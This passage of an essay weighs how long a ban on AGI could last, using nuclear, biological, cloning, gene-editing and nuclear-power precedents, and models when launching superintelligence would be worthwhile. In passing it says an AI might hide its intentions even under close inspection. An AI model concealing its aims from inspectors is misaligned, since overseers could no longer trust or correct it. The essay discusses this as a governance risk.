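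The reply that superintelligence could also bring tyranny gets weaker the longer the ban lasts. Suppose that building superintelligence today carried a 30% chance of giving a small group permanent control, and that a ban carried a 0.5% chance each year that someone would use its enforcement system to set up a permanent tyranny. After about 70 years, the ban's cumulative risk would pass 30%, and after 300 years it would reach 78%. The result would change if the yearly risk kept shrinking, but that risk is more likely to grow, since surveillance has to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper.

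A 30-year ban does better in the same example, but only if people use the time well. It carries a 14% chance of tyranny, and the danger of superintelligence remains when it ends. To come out ahead, governments would have to cut that danger from the original 30% to below about 19% during the ban. Three decades of work on better institutions could plausibly achieve this, but the treaty would not ensure it.

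Bostrom also warned that building a system of total surveillance is risky even if nobody means to use it, because somebody later might. He suggested designing the system so that several independent parties have to consent before it operates, and so that each official sees only the information needed for the task. This could work against a corrupt officer or a single ambitious government, but it offers less protection if all the parties agree to abuse the system. The supervisors would also be best placed to break the ban, since they would know where the chips were, which methods were forbidden and where inspectors were not looking.

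Time limits would offer some protection. If powers expired unless legislatures renewed them, people could drop any that no longer seemed justified. But the ban could also fail at each renewal. The draft treaty instead stays in force until governments end it, so the surveillance would also continue by default. Its conditions for ending the ban, such as an expert consensus that alignment methods work, leave a lot to judgment. Governments that had grown used to the powers over decades would be among the judges, and they could keep the powers simply by continuing to find that the conditions had not been met.

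## What past bans on technology show

Governments and scientists have held back from dangerous technologies before, which gives some idea of how long a ban on self-improving AGI could last. Matthijs Maas, who works on the law and governance of AI, collected cases in *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog. He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. His cases are technologies that seemed strategically promising, and often inevitable, to people at the time, but that arrived late or never.

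Some technologies were delayed for a long time. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, people chose not to build a technology they had considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

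Maas concludes that states have shown more restraint than their interests alone would predict, and often more than people at the time expected. He recommends studying restraint over AI as a backup strategy, but doesn't infer that it would be easy.

Maas's list refutes the claim that people always build whatever they can, but it is weaker evidence of restraint than its length suggests. The late arrival of the flying shuttle doesn't meet his own definition of restraint, because nobody decided against it. Many of the abandoned weapons were expensive and of doubtful use, and Maas admits that motives are hard to separate. The list also leaves out the tempting technologies that people did build, so it can't show how often restraint succeeds.

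The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. For a ban on AGI, it also matters how far the restraint went. People may never invent a technology, invent it but not use it, keep it rare, or merely get it later.

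### Nuclear weapons

President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). By 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device in 1974. There are nine today, and they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces*.

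Most of the countries that considered building nuclear weapons never acquired them. Bleek (2017) found in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* that 31 countries had explored a weapons program, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa, one of the ten, later dismantled its six warheads. About a third of the countries that explored a program acquired weapons, compared with more than half of those that launched one.

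The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in force since 1970, commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who makes grants for work on nuclear risk, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence because it had no effective verification and several countries with active weapons programs stayed outside it. India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed the major powers, and they began to strengthen the system. They renewed security guarantees to allies who gave up the bomb, and exporters agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under international inspection. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret program in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote stricter rules, which about 140 states have accepted.

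Robichaud thinks the treaty worked mainly because most governments decided, on balance, that they did not want the bomb. He concludes that weak first rules on AI are no reason for despair, since rules can be strengthened after a warning. By his count, strengthening the nuclear rules took three decades, and it was possible because India's test and Iraq's program were failures the world could survive.

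People invented nuclear weapons, used them and then kept them rare. Four countries have become nuclear powers since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), or one every 14 years. If a single new nuclear power had been enough to cause a catastrophe, the treaty would have failed in 1974, four years after it began. The record is better among members, since only North Korea joined the treaty and then built a bomb, after announcing its withdrawal in 2003. But for AGI, non-members matter just as much, because a superintelligence built in a country that never signed would be just as dangerous.

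Supporters of a ban on superintelligence cite this history in its favor. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well for over eighty years and that another eighty without superintelligence might be enough. The comparison makes a ban look easier than it would be, because the bomb already existed when those eighty years began. The world avoided a nuclear war in that time, but a ban on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from building it at all.

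The same page presents the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. But inspectors have since had no access to any Iranian facility except the Bushehr power plant, and the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Before the strikes, the agency calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb. The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов* reported that Iran's Assembly of Experts urged the country's leaders on 12 November 2026 to consider leaving the NPT. The strikes may have delayed a bomb, but they also ended the inspections needed to estimate the length of the delay.

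The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran. The previous two, in 2015 and 2022, had also each broken down over a single regional issue (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Experts told AFP that the treaty survives with diminished legitimacy (Geo News, 2026, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*). The yearly chance of a breach can therefore rise again after decades of falling.

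### Biological weapons

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The convention took effect in March 1975 and forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that looked after the Biological Weapons Convention, and it secretly expanded its biological weapons program while the treaty was coming into force. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the West learned the scale of the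 program only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

People had biological weapons long before the Biological Weapons Convention and have seldom used them since. But the Soviet Union kept making them in secret, so the treaty did not end secret development, as a ban on AGI would have to. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay in favor of holding off, natezsharpe lists the convention as a success but concedes that it was a fairly easy choice, since governments had more effective weapons and no direct economic reason to keep these.

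Inspectors would probably have made cheating harder, but they would have needed access to both the military plants and the supposedly civilian ones. MIRI's draft treaty on AI provides for inspectors but allows lighter inspection of sensitive military sites, which would leave room for a program like the one at Sverdlovsk.

### Cloning and gene editing of humans

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, their only success in 277 attempts. Many countries soon outlawed cloning people, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The technique kept improving in animals. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced two healthy cloned monkeys, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. A determined laboratory could probably clone a person after many failed pregnancies, yet nobody has produced credible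 evidence of a cloned baby.

People developed cloning in animals and, in almost thirty years, have not used it on themselves. This is probably the best record of any case here, although demand for cloned children is small. As natezsharpe points out, a human clone takes years to grow up, so anyone hoping to profit would wait a long time to learn whether it had worked.

Editing human genes in ways that descendants inherit has gone differently. In 2012 biologists showed how to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later the Chinese biologist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third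 child followed. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

The taboo among scientists against heritable gene editing therefore lasted six years after the invention of CRISPR. It recovered because other scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment and China tightened its law, which has kept heritable editing rare. Interest has since revived, and in 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on edited embryos. The public learned of the twins only after their birth, when a journalist found documents about the trial and He Jiankui posted videos about it. A developer who broke a ban on AGI would have less reason than He Jiankui to announce it.

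### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the case closest to AI in commercial value, and nobody has banned it worldwide. In some countries, rules and public opposition made it so expensive that companies stopped building plants. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold. The American regulator approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990.

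New technologies normally get cheaper as companies build more of them, and until about 1970 nuclear reactors did too. Then fewer orders meant fewer chances to try new designs and learn from them, so costs did not fall, and high costs discouraged further orders. Regulators helped to keep this cycle going, because the public blames them for an accident at a plant they approved but rarely for blocking one. A ban that starts a cycle like this gets easier to maintain over time, as an indefinite ban on AGI would need to.

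The slowdown in nuclear power was partial and local. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, but its total output reached a record in 2024. France, which began a large building program in 1974, gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, and China is building more reactors than any other country. People have used nuclear power for seventy years, though the restrictions delayed it and made it less common than it would otherwise have been.

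AI Impacts estimates that some countries lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by refusing nuclear power. It concludes that social norms backed by regulation can hold back even very valuable technologies. The main reason it gives for doubt is that much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no company can sell, so any one company had much less to gain than society did.

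| Technology | How far restraint went | Longest record | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Invented, used, then kept rare | 56 years under the NPT | Four new nuclear powers since 1970 |
| Biological weapons | Invented, seldom used | 51 years under the convention | Large secret Soviet program |
| Cloning of people | Invented in animals, not used on people | About 30 years | None verified |
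| Heritable gene editing | Invented, used, then kept rare | Six years before the first use | Three children in China |
| Nuclear power | Invented, widely used, made rarer and later | Decades, in some countries | Not applicable, as other countries kept building |

People invented every technology in the table. Maas's list includes some that were never invented, such as Teller's bomb. Most of those had one possible customer and no commercial market, whereas companies all over the world would buy AGI.

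### What carries over to AI

A ban on AGI could borrow most from the control of nuclear materials. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them compare advanced chips with highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Few factories can make either, and both are needed in large quantities. Mauricio Baker, whose work the review covers, argues that inspecting AI could become about as manageable as inspecting nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early.

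But the comparison with nuclear weapons gets weaker over time. Physics dictates the minimum amount of fissile material a bomb needs, so a quantity that was worth guarding in 1970 is still worth guarding today. By contrast, the compute needed to train a given AI may fall by a factor of three every year. Chips also give off no radiation that could help an inspector find them. And a thief who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they can store, which is impossible with plutonium.

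Expert taboos could also work for AI, since frontier research depends on a fairly small profession. But the history of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, suggests that such taboos can break down quickly. For years climate scientists avoided studying it. Then, according to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A taboo would also be harder to establish in AI because people have already built careers on it.

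The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence of what can happen without inspections, and the nuclear treaty is evidence of how much inspections have to improve after the first version. AI Impacts warns that a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, so inspectors may have nothing as visible as a half-built reactor to look for.

The commercial value of AI is a larger obstacle to a ban than any that governments faced with weapons. A state that gives up nuclear weapons loses no medicines, software or tax revenue. This is why many critics in Hatz's review object to comparing a general-purpose technology with a narrow class of weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the nuclear model inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz replies that the differences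 can make a comparison useful, for example by showing that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

The most useful precedent may be the Baruch Plan, which failed. The United States proposed it to the United Nations in 1946, and it would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The plan resembles MIRI's draft AI treaty more closely than the NPT does. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. They argue that the NPT succeeded only because the two superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted fewer rivals. MIRI's draft meets the Soviet objection by giving China the same veto as the United States. But countries like India could still object, as India refused to join the NPT partly because it let some states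 keep nuclear weapons while denying them to others.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives a reason to expect better compliance with a ban on superintelligence. A nuclear weapon helps protect its owner from attack, but governments that expected a superintelligence to kill its own makers would have no selfish reason to build one. The argument is strong if that belief is widespread. Fear of nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima, when everyone could see the damage, and several works in Hatz's review note that no comparable consensus exists about AI.

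The last difference is how much harm one failure could do. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the danger. AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world, in which case a ban as effective as the restrictions on nuclear power would fall far short. People could still respond after earlier failures, such as a few nuclear states, a secret anthrax plant and three gene-edited children.

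### Why the historical record misleads

Counting past bans doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often they hold, because broken bans are easier to notice than successful ones. Maas argues that people are too pessimistic about bans because they forget abandoned technologies and tend to assume in hindsight that those technologies would never have worked. Broken bans make news, so far more people know about North Korea's bomb than know that Sweden once considered building one.

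Other distortions make the record look better than it is. Undetected violations aren't counted, so anyone listing arms treaties in 1978 would probably have called the Biological Weapons Convention a success, because the Soviet Union's violations were still secret. Researchers who look for examples of restraint will find them, and may include technologies that governments dropped because they were useless. The record also includes only failures that humanity survived, and archival work can't correct for this because nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone.

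The cases are not independent either. As natezsharpe notes, many of the successful agreements date from between 1963 and 1975, which may have been an unusually good time for them. The United States and the Soviet Union were behind most of them, and if five treaties lasted because those two countries wanted them to, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### Decades and centuries

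Even with those corrections, the record supports the conclusion that powerful states can keep a technology rare for fifty or sixty years when it is hard to hide and most governments don't much want it. Bans that are never breached are rarer. Apart from human cloning, the clearest example is the 1967 treaty that forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, which no country is known to have broken in 59 years. Rivals can detect such weapons fairly easily, and countries can already threaten one another with missiles on the ground. AGI would be much more useful than cloned children or bombs in orbit, and probably harder to detect. A forty-year ban on AGI would therefore have to last about as long as the best precedents, under harder conditions.

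The record of past bans provides almost no evidence about whether a ban could last for centuries. Suppose a ban has held for fifty years. The chance of that is 95% if the yearly chance of breach is 0.1%, and 99.5% if it is 0.01%, so the fifty years barely help distinguish the two rates. Yet the ban would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years at the higher rate and a 90% chance at the lower one. Even with a yearly chance of 1%, which makes a thousand-year ban practically impossible, a ban would last fifty years 61% of the time.

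Maas does list one restriction that lasted 250 years, the suppression of firearms by Japan's Tokugawa rulers. They limited guns without eliminating them, in a country that was largely closed to foreigners and at peace. Other countries kept improving their weapons, and in 1853 American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. A worldwide ban would leave no outside country to keep developing the technology, but it would have to include countries with nothing to gain from isolation.

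The ban on poison gas is the closest thing to a worldwide example. Governments agreed in 1899 not to fire shells designed to spread it. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and both sides were soon using gas. A new treaty followed in 1925, but Italy used gas in Ethiopia ten years later, and Iraq and Syria have used it since. Each time, most countries condemned the breach and some later strengthened the rules, so the ban has survived repeated violations and is stronger on paper than when it began more than a century ago.

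## If suppression could last: whether never to build it

We cannot tell from past bans whether a ban on AGI would last for centuries. If one did, people would never face a misaligned superintelligence, but they would also go without the help of a safe one. Even leaving aside any loss of liberty from enforcement, whether this would be better overall depends on how dangerous and how useful a superintelligence would be, and on whether the interests of people who do not yet exist count.

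### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence with the right aims could cure diseases and reverse aging. He therefore likens building it to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette, the common comparison. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means he counts only the interests of people now alive.

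In Bostrom's simplest model, the launch is a single event and the choice is between launching today and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone's yearly chance of dying would stay at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

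Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives each person an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general rule also allows for life getting better or worse. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. If these stay constant, people live another 1/*m*₀ or 1/*m*₁ years on average. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be positive numbers for how good a year of life is before and after the launch. Never launching is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

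*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and no change in quality of life, the limit is again 97%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. With the same doubling, it would rise to 67% in the case where people gain only 20 years.

The rule concerns the chance that everyone dies, which may be lower than the chance of misalignment. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could exceed 97%. But the rule doesn't account for outcomes worse than death, because *q*₁ has to be positive. For example, a small group that controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else alive in misery.

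Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Bostrom's whole calculation and still refuse to launch. If the chance of universal death is 99%, launching gives people an average of 14 more years of life instead of 40. So they disagree with Bostrom partly about how likely catastrophe is, which no ethical argument will settle.

### How far the limit depends on the assumptions

The 97% limit is based on valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In his later models he uses a standard economic formula in which *N* years are worth *N*^(1−γ), so extra years count for less as γ rises. He sets γ at 0.26, based on health economics research. In the choice between now and never, that lowers the limit only to 93%.

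But a person with a γ of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, which still sounds reckless. Suppose someone would accept at most a 10% chance of death for that doubling. Going from 40 years to 1,400 is a little over five doublings, so by the same formula they would accept a risk of up to 42%.

Some people also care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's middle value, 40 years of expected life count as about 18 and 1,400 as about 33, and the limit falls to 44%. For someone who is also as cautious as the person in the last example, it falls to roughly 10%.

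The medicine might not work, or people might get it without superintelligence. These doubts affect Bostrom's limit less, because a gain of 1,400 years outweighs 40 years even when it is fairly unlikely. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main example | Launching is better if the chance that everyone dies is below |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Extra years count for less (γ = 0.26) | 93% |
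| Only a 10% chance that the medicine works, and otherwise no gain | 77% |
| A 25% chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence | 73% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| At most a 10% risk of death accepted for each doubling of life | 42% |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years | 33% |
| Only a 1% chance that the medicine works, and otherwise no gain | 25% |

The limit also differs from person to person. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, a young person with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25%, and an old person with eight years left should accept up to 71%. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. A permanent ban would therefore hurt them the most, if the medicine worked and reached them.

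None of this justifies the confidence that a figure like 97% suggests. The calculation does show that a small risk of extinction is not enough to make a permanent ban good for people alive today, unless they care little about living longer, which may be true of many. Governments give longer life spans a low priority, and some people would dislike a world of thousand-year lives almost as much as they fear extinction.

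### Killing some people to lengthen the lives of others

By the same calculation, it would be worth killing 97% of people today if the other 3% could then live 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years a person instead of 40. Critics of the paper raised this objection, and it is hard to avoid because Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Almost everyone would call such a plan mass murder. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% risk of killing everyone is worse, because about 240 million people would survive the massacre and could have children and rebuild.

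Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable one. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that the massacre would leave people with far more unequal lives than a shared gamble would. These are real differences, but launching is also an act, and it would impose the risk on people who had never agreed to it. The objection shows that expected years of life cannot be the only test of whether a launch is right, but the years lost under a permanent ban may still matter.

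In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions that a surgeon also needs the patient's consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also argues that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being and ignores their other preferences, such as wanting humanity to continue after them. He thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030, let alone 95%, for the prospect of living to 1,000.

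That last claim is a guess without survey evidence, but his point about consent is strong. It also applies to a permanent ban, since the people who voted for one would be deciding for patients who might want to take the risk. They would also be deciding for future generations, who could not consent.

Häggström is also angry about how the paper might be used. He thinks its restriction to people now alive gives Bostrom deniability, because Bostrom can say he only worked out what one moral view implies while policymakers take away the message that they should hurry. Bostrom does write, accurately, that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many practical considerations it leaves out. But many readers will better remember the slogan he offers to those who want a practical conclusion, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which recommends moving quickly to AGI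 and then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

### Counting the people who might come later

Häggström finds the focus on existing people uncharacteristic of Bostrom, who is better known for counting future generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated what humanity loses by delaying its spread into space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

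Even so, Bostrom concluded that *total utilitarians*, who want as much well-being as possible and count possible future people equally with the living, should accept long delays to reduce the risk of extinction. If good lives could continue for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of them. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point would also lose 1% on average. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a total utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk by a single percentage point. In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that someone with a person-affecting view, which he returned to in 2026, would have to balance safety against speed.

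The argument supports a very long delay but not a permanent ban. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as anything that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential. By that definition, a ban on AGI that kept people on one planet forever would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably.

A total utilitarian choosing between launching now and never launching would accept even greater risks than someone who counted only people alive today. Suppose humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average under a permanent ban and for a million years after a successful launch, with the same number of people alive at any time and equally good lives. Launching would be better at any risk of extinction below 99.9%. If launching later were also an option, the same person would wait a long time to reduce the risk, because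 a successful launch later is worth almost as much as one now.

The chance of other disasters during the wait makes this person less patient. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed those disasters against the risk from AI and found, to his surprise, that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept still larger risks.

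A ban on AGI would not necessarily keep people on Earth, since they could still build spacecraft. Bostrom's estimate of ten trillion lives a second assumes ordinary biological people. He also estimated that computers simulating human minds around each star could support about 10^38 lives a century, compared with 10^23 biological ones. A computer running a human mind would match people at intellectual tasks, so a ban on AGI would presumably forbid it. The loss from a permanent ban therefore depends largely on whether simulated lives count as much as ours, and on whether people could settle other stars without AGI.

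Matthew Barnett, who opposed a long halt in an online debate about pausing AI, lists four assumptions behind Bostrom's argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*:

- Settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one.
- Replacing everyone now alive with equally happy strangers would cost nothing morally.
- A civilization that spread into space after a long delay would be as valuable as one that did so soon.
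- Lives in the distant future matter as much as lives today.

Barnett finds none of them overwhelmingly compelling. He thinks the third is weak because people's values would change greatly during a million-year delay. He argues that if human values are so fragile that a slightly misaligned AI would ruin the future, ordinary cultural change could ruin it too.

The fourth assumption affects the numbers most. If future lives counted for 1% less for each year they lie in the future, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction would be worth a delay of only about one year. State risk also shortens the delay worth accepting, even if future lives count in full. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the same cut would be worth a delay of about ten years. The ten-million-year figure therefore also depends on humanity being almost perfectly safe while it waits.

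### Muddling along without AGI

Supporters of "never" can reply that the world would be fine without AGI. They point out that the long halt in approving American nuclear plants would have alarmed an energy planner in 1978, yet the economy kept growing and people invented other things. A ban on AGI might likewise stop one field while the rest of society carried on. If income per person grew by 2% a year, people would be about seven times as rich after a century. Medicine would keep improving, and companies could still build AI for particular tasks, such as AlphaFold, which has already changed biology. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, which argues for closing off uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence "at least for a while", proposes building many other kinds of AI in the meantime.

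This gives existing people and their children a decent life without a large gamble, which is enough for anyone who thinks it wrong to risk everyone's life for a better future. It is less persuasive to someone who counts all the good the future could hold. Even a world that gets seven times richer would lack whatever only AGI could provide, and Barnett notes that many economic models predict far larger gains from AI, perhaps making people several orders of magnitude richer. The nuclear comparison is also too reassuring, because power companies could burn coal and gas instead of using nuclear power.

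In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander is much gloomier, predicting that a future without AI would be "short and grim". He thinks humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology, and that otherwise economic stagnation, falling birth rates and authoritarian politics would impoverish the world. He puts the chance of death or a decline like Venezuela's within a century at over 50%, and the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%.

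The two percentages measure different things. Venezuela's decline has been terrible, but a country can recover from a decline like that, and nobody recovers from extinction. If extinction made up a fifth of Alexander's 50%, it would come to 10%, half of his figure for AI. He supports the rest of his estimate mostly with trends such as slower scientific progress, which is much less severe than collapse. AI could also make some of these dangers worse, for example by helping people design biological weapons. Alexander himself thinks that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the danger of social collapse, and he doesn't conclude that developers should race ahead.

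His worry is more serious for a permanent ban than for a pause, because state risks keep adding up. If half of all civilizations collapsed in each century, about 3% would last 500 years. People may find another way to make the world much safer, such as better defenses against engineered diseases, but ruling out AGI forever means betting that they will.

### Why MIRI does not want a permanent ban

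Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a ban could last forever, and they would not want one to. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they write that keeping humanity as it is would be a poor choice even if it required no draconian control. They think people's descendants deserve to explore the stars, build a flourishing civilization there and become whatever they wish. They also reject the claim that society must either accept the risks of developing AI at full speed or fade out on a single planet, because there may be safer routes to an equally good future. They say they have nothing against AI or technology as such.

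Their position differs from that of Sanders and Casar, who want a permanent ban. A permanent ban and an indefinite ban protect people equally well while in force, but only the indefinite ban leaves later generations a choice. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a related idea, the *long reflection*. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes this as a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a flourishing society would look like. It could last a very long time, but people would be free to choose AGI at the end.

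The best argument for a permanent ban is that people could lift a reversible one by mistake. If each generation had a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that AGI was safe, the chance of such a mistake within four generations would be about 19%. But calling a ban permanent would do little to prevent this, since a later legislature can repeal what an earlier one passed. The label would help mainly by creating a taboo, which could also discourage the safety research that might one day make the ban unnecessary.

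A ban that was meant to end might also become permanent without anyone deciding it should. In 1958 governments suspended nuclear tests above ground, and in 1963 they turned the halt into a treaty. Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power in 2011 became part of a plan to abandon it. Barnett cites both cases but notes that scientists soon lifted their 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research. He expects a pause in AI to be extended by default if developers have to prove their systems are safe, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close inspection. He doubts anyone could prove this within decades, or perhaps centuries.

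Bostrom adds a psychological reason. People discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, so a swimmer who plans to get into cold water may keep deciding to wait another minute. The people in charge of a ban could keep putting off its end in the same way. They would rarely be very old or very sick, so waiting would usually suit them, and their successors would have their own reasons to wait. Competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body with broad discretion could keep postponing. MIRI's draft treaty would create such a body, which could choose to wait at every review.

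Even a permanent ban on AGI would not keep intelligence at its present level. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if people hold off superintelligent machines for several decades, they will have to deal with genetic engineering that makes some humans significantly smarter. These smarter humans might make AI safe, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, but as with AI, everyone else might be unable to understand their plans or take power back from them. They would probably be less dangerous than a superintelligence, since they would grow up slowly among other people and nobody could copy them quickly. They could still find cheaper ways to train AI, which would make the ban harder to enforce.

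Governments that wanted to avoid all this would also have to ban human enhancement, which would restrict what parents may do. Alexander thinks enhancement would be even easier to ban than AI. If governments banned both, people no smarter than today's would have to deal with every other danger on their own.

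## If suppression only delays: what the time is worth

Many people who want to slow AI down expect superintelligence to arrive anyway. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan for delaying it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

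Ten extra years are worth having only if people use them. The main danger lies in the transition to superintelligence, so delaying the transition doesn't reduce the danger unless something improves in the meantime, such as the methods for giving AI the right aims or the institutions that would control AI.

### How long to wait

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today has a probability *P*₀ of killing everyone, and that safety work makes this probability fall at a steady rate *k*. After *t* years it is

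*P* = *P*₀ × *e*^(−*kt*).

Meanwhile people go on dying of other causes. If they have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. Call this rate *m*. The model leaves out the years people live before the launch, since these are few compared with the centuries that a success might add. The chance that an average person alive today lives to see a successful launch is then

*e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*).

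For someone still alive, another year of waiting adds about *k* × *P* to this chance, because the launch gets safer. It also takes away about *m* × (1 − *P*), because the person may die first. The gain and the loss are equal when

*P* = *m* / (*m* + *k*).

Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the risk has fallen to that level. If *k* is 10%, that level is 0.025/0.125, or 20%, and getting there from a 50% risk takes about nine years. The table shows other rates, also starting from 50%.

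| Yearly rate of safety progress (*k*) | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of living to see a success |
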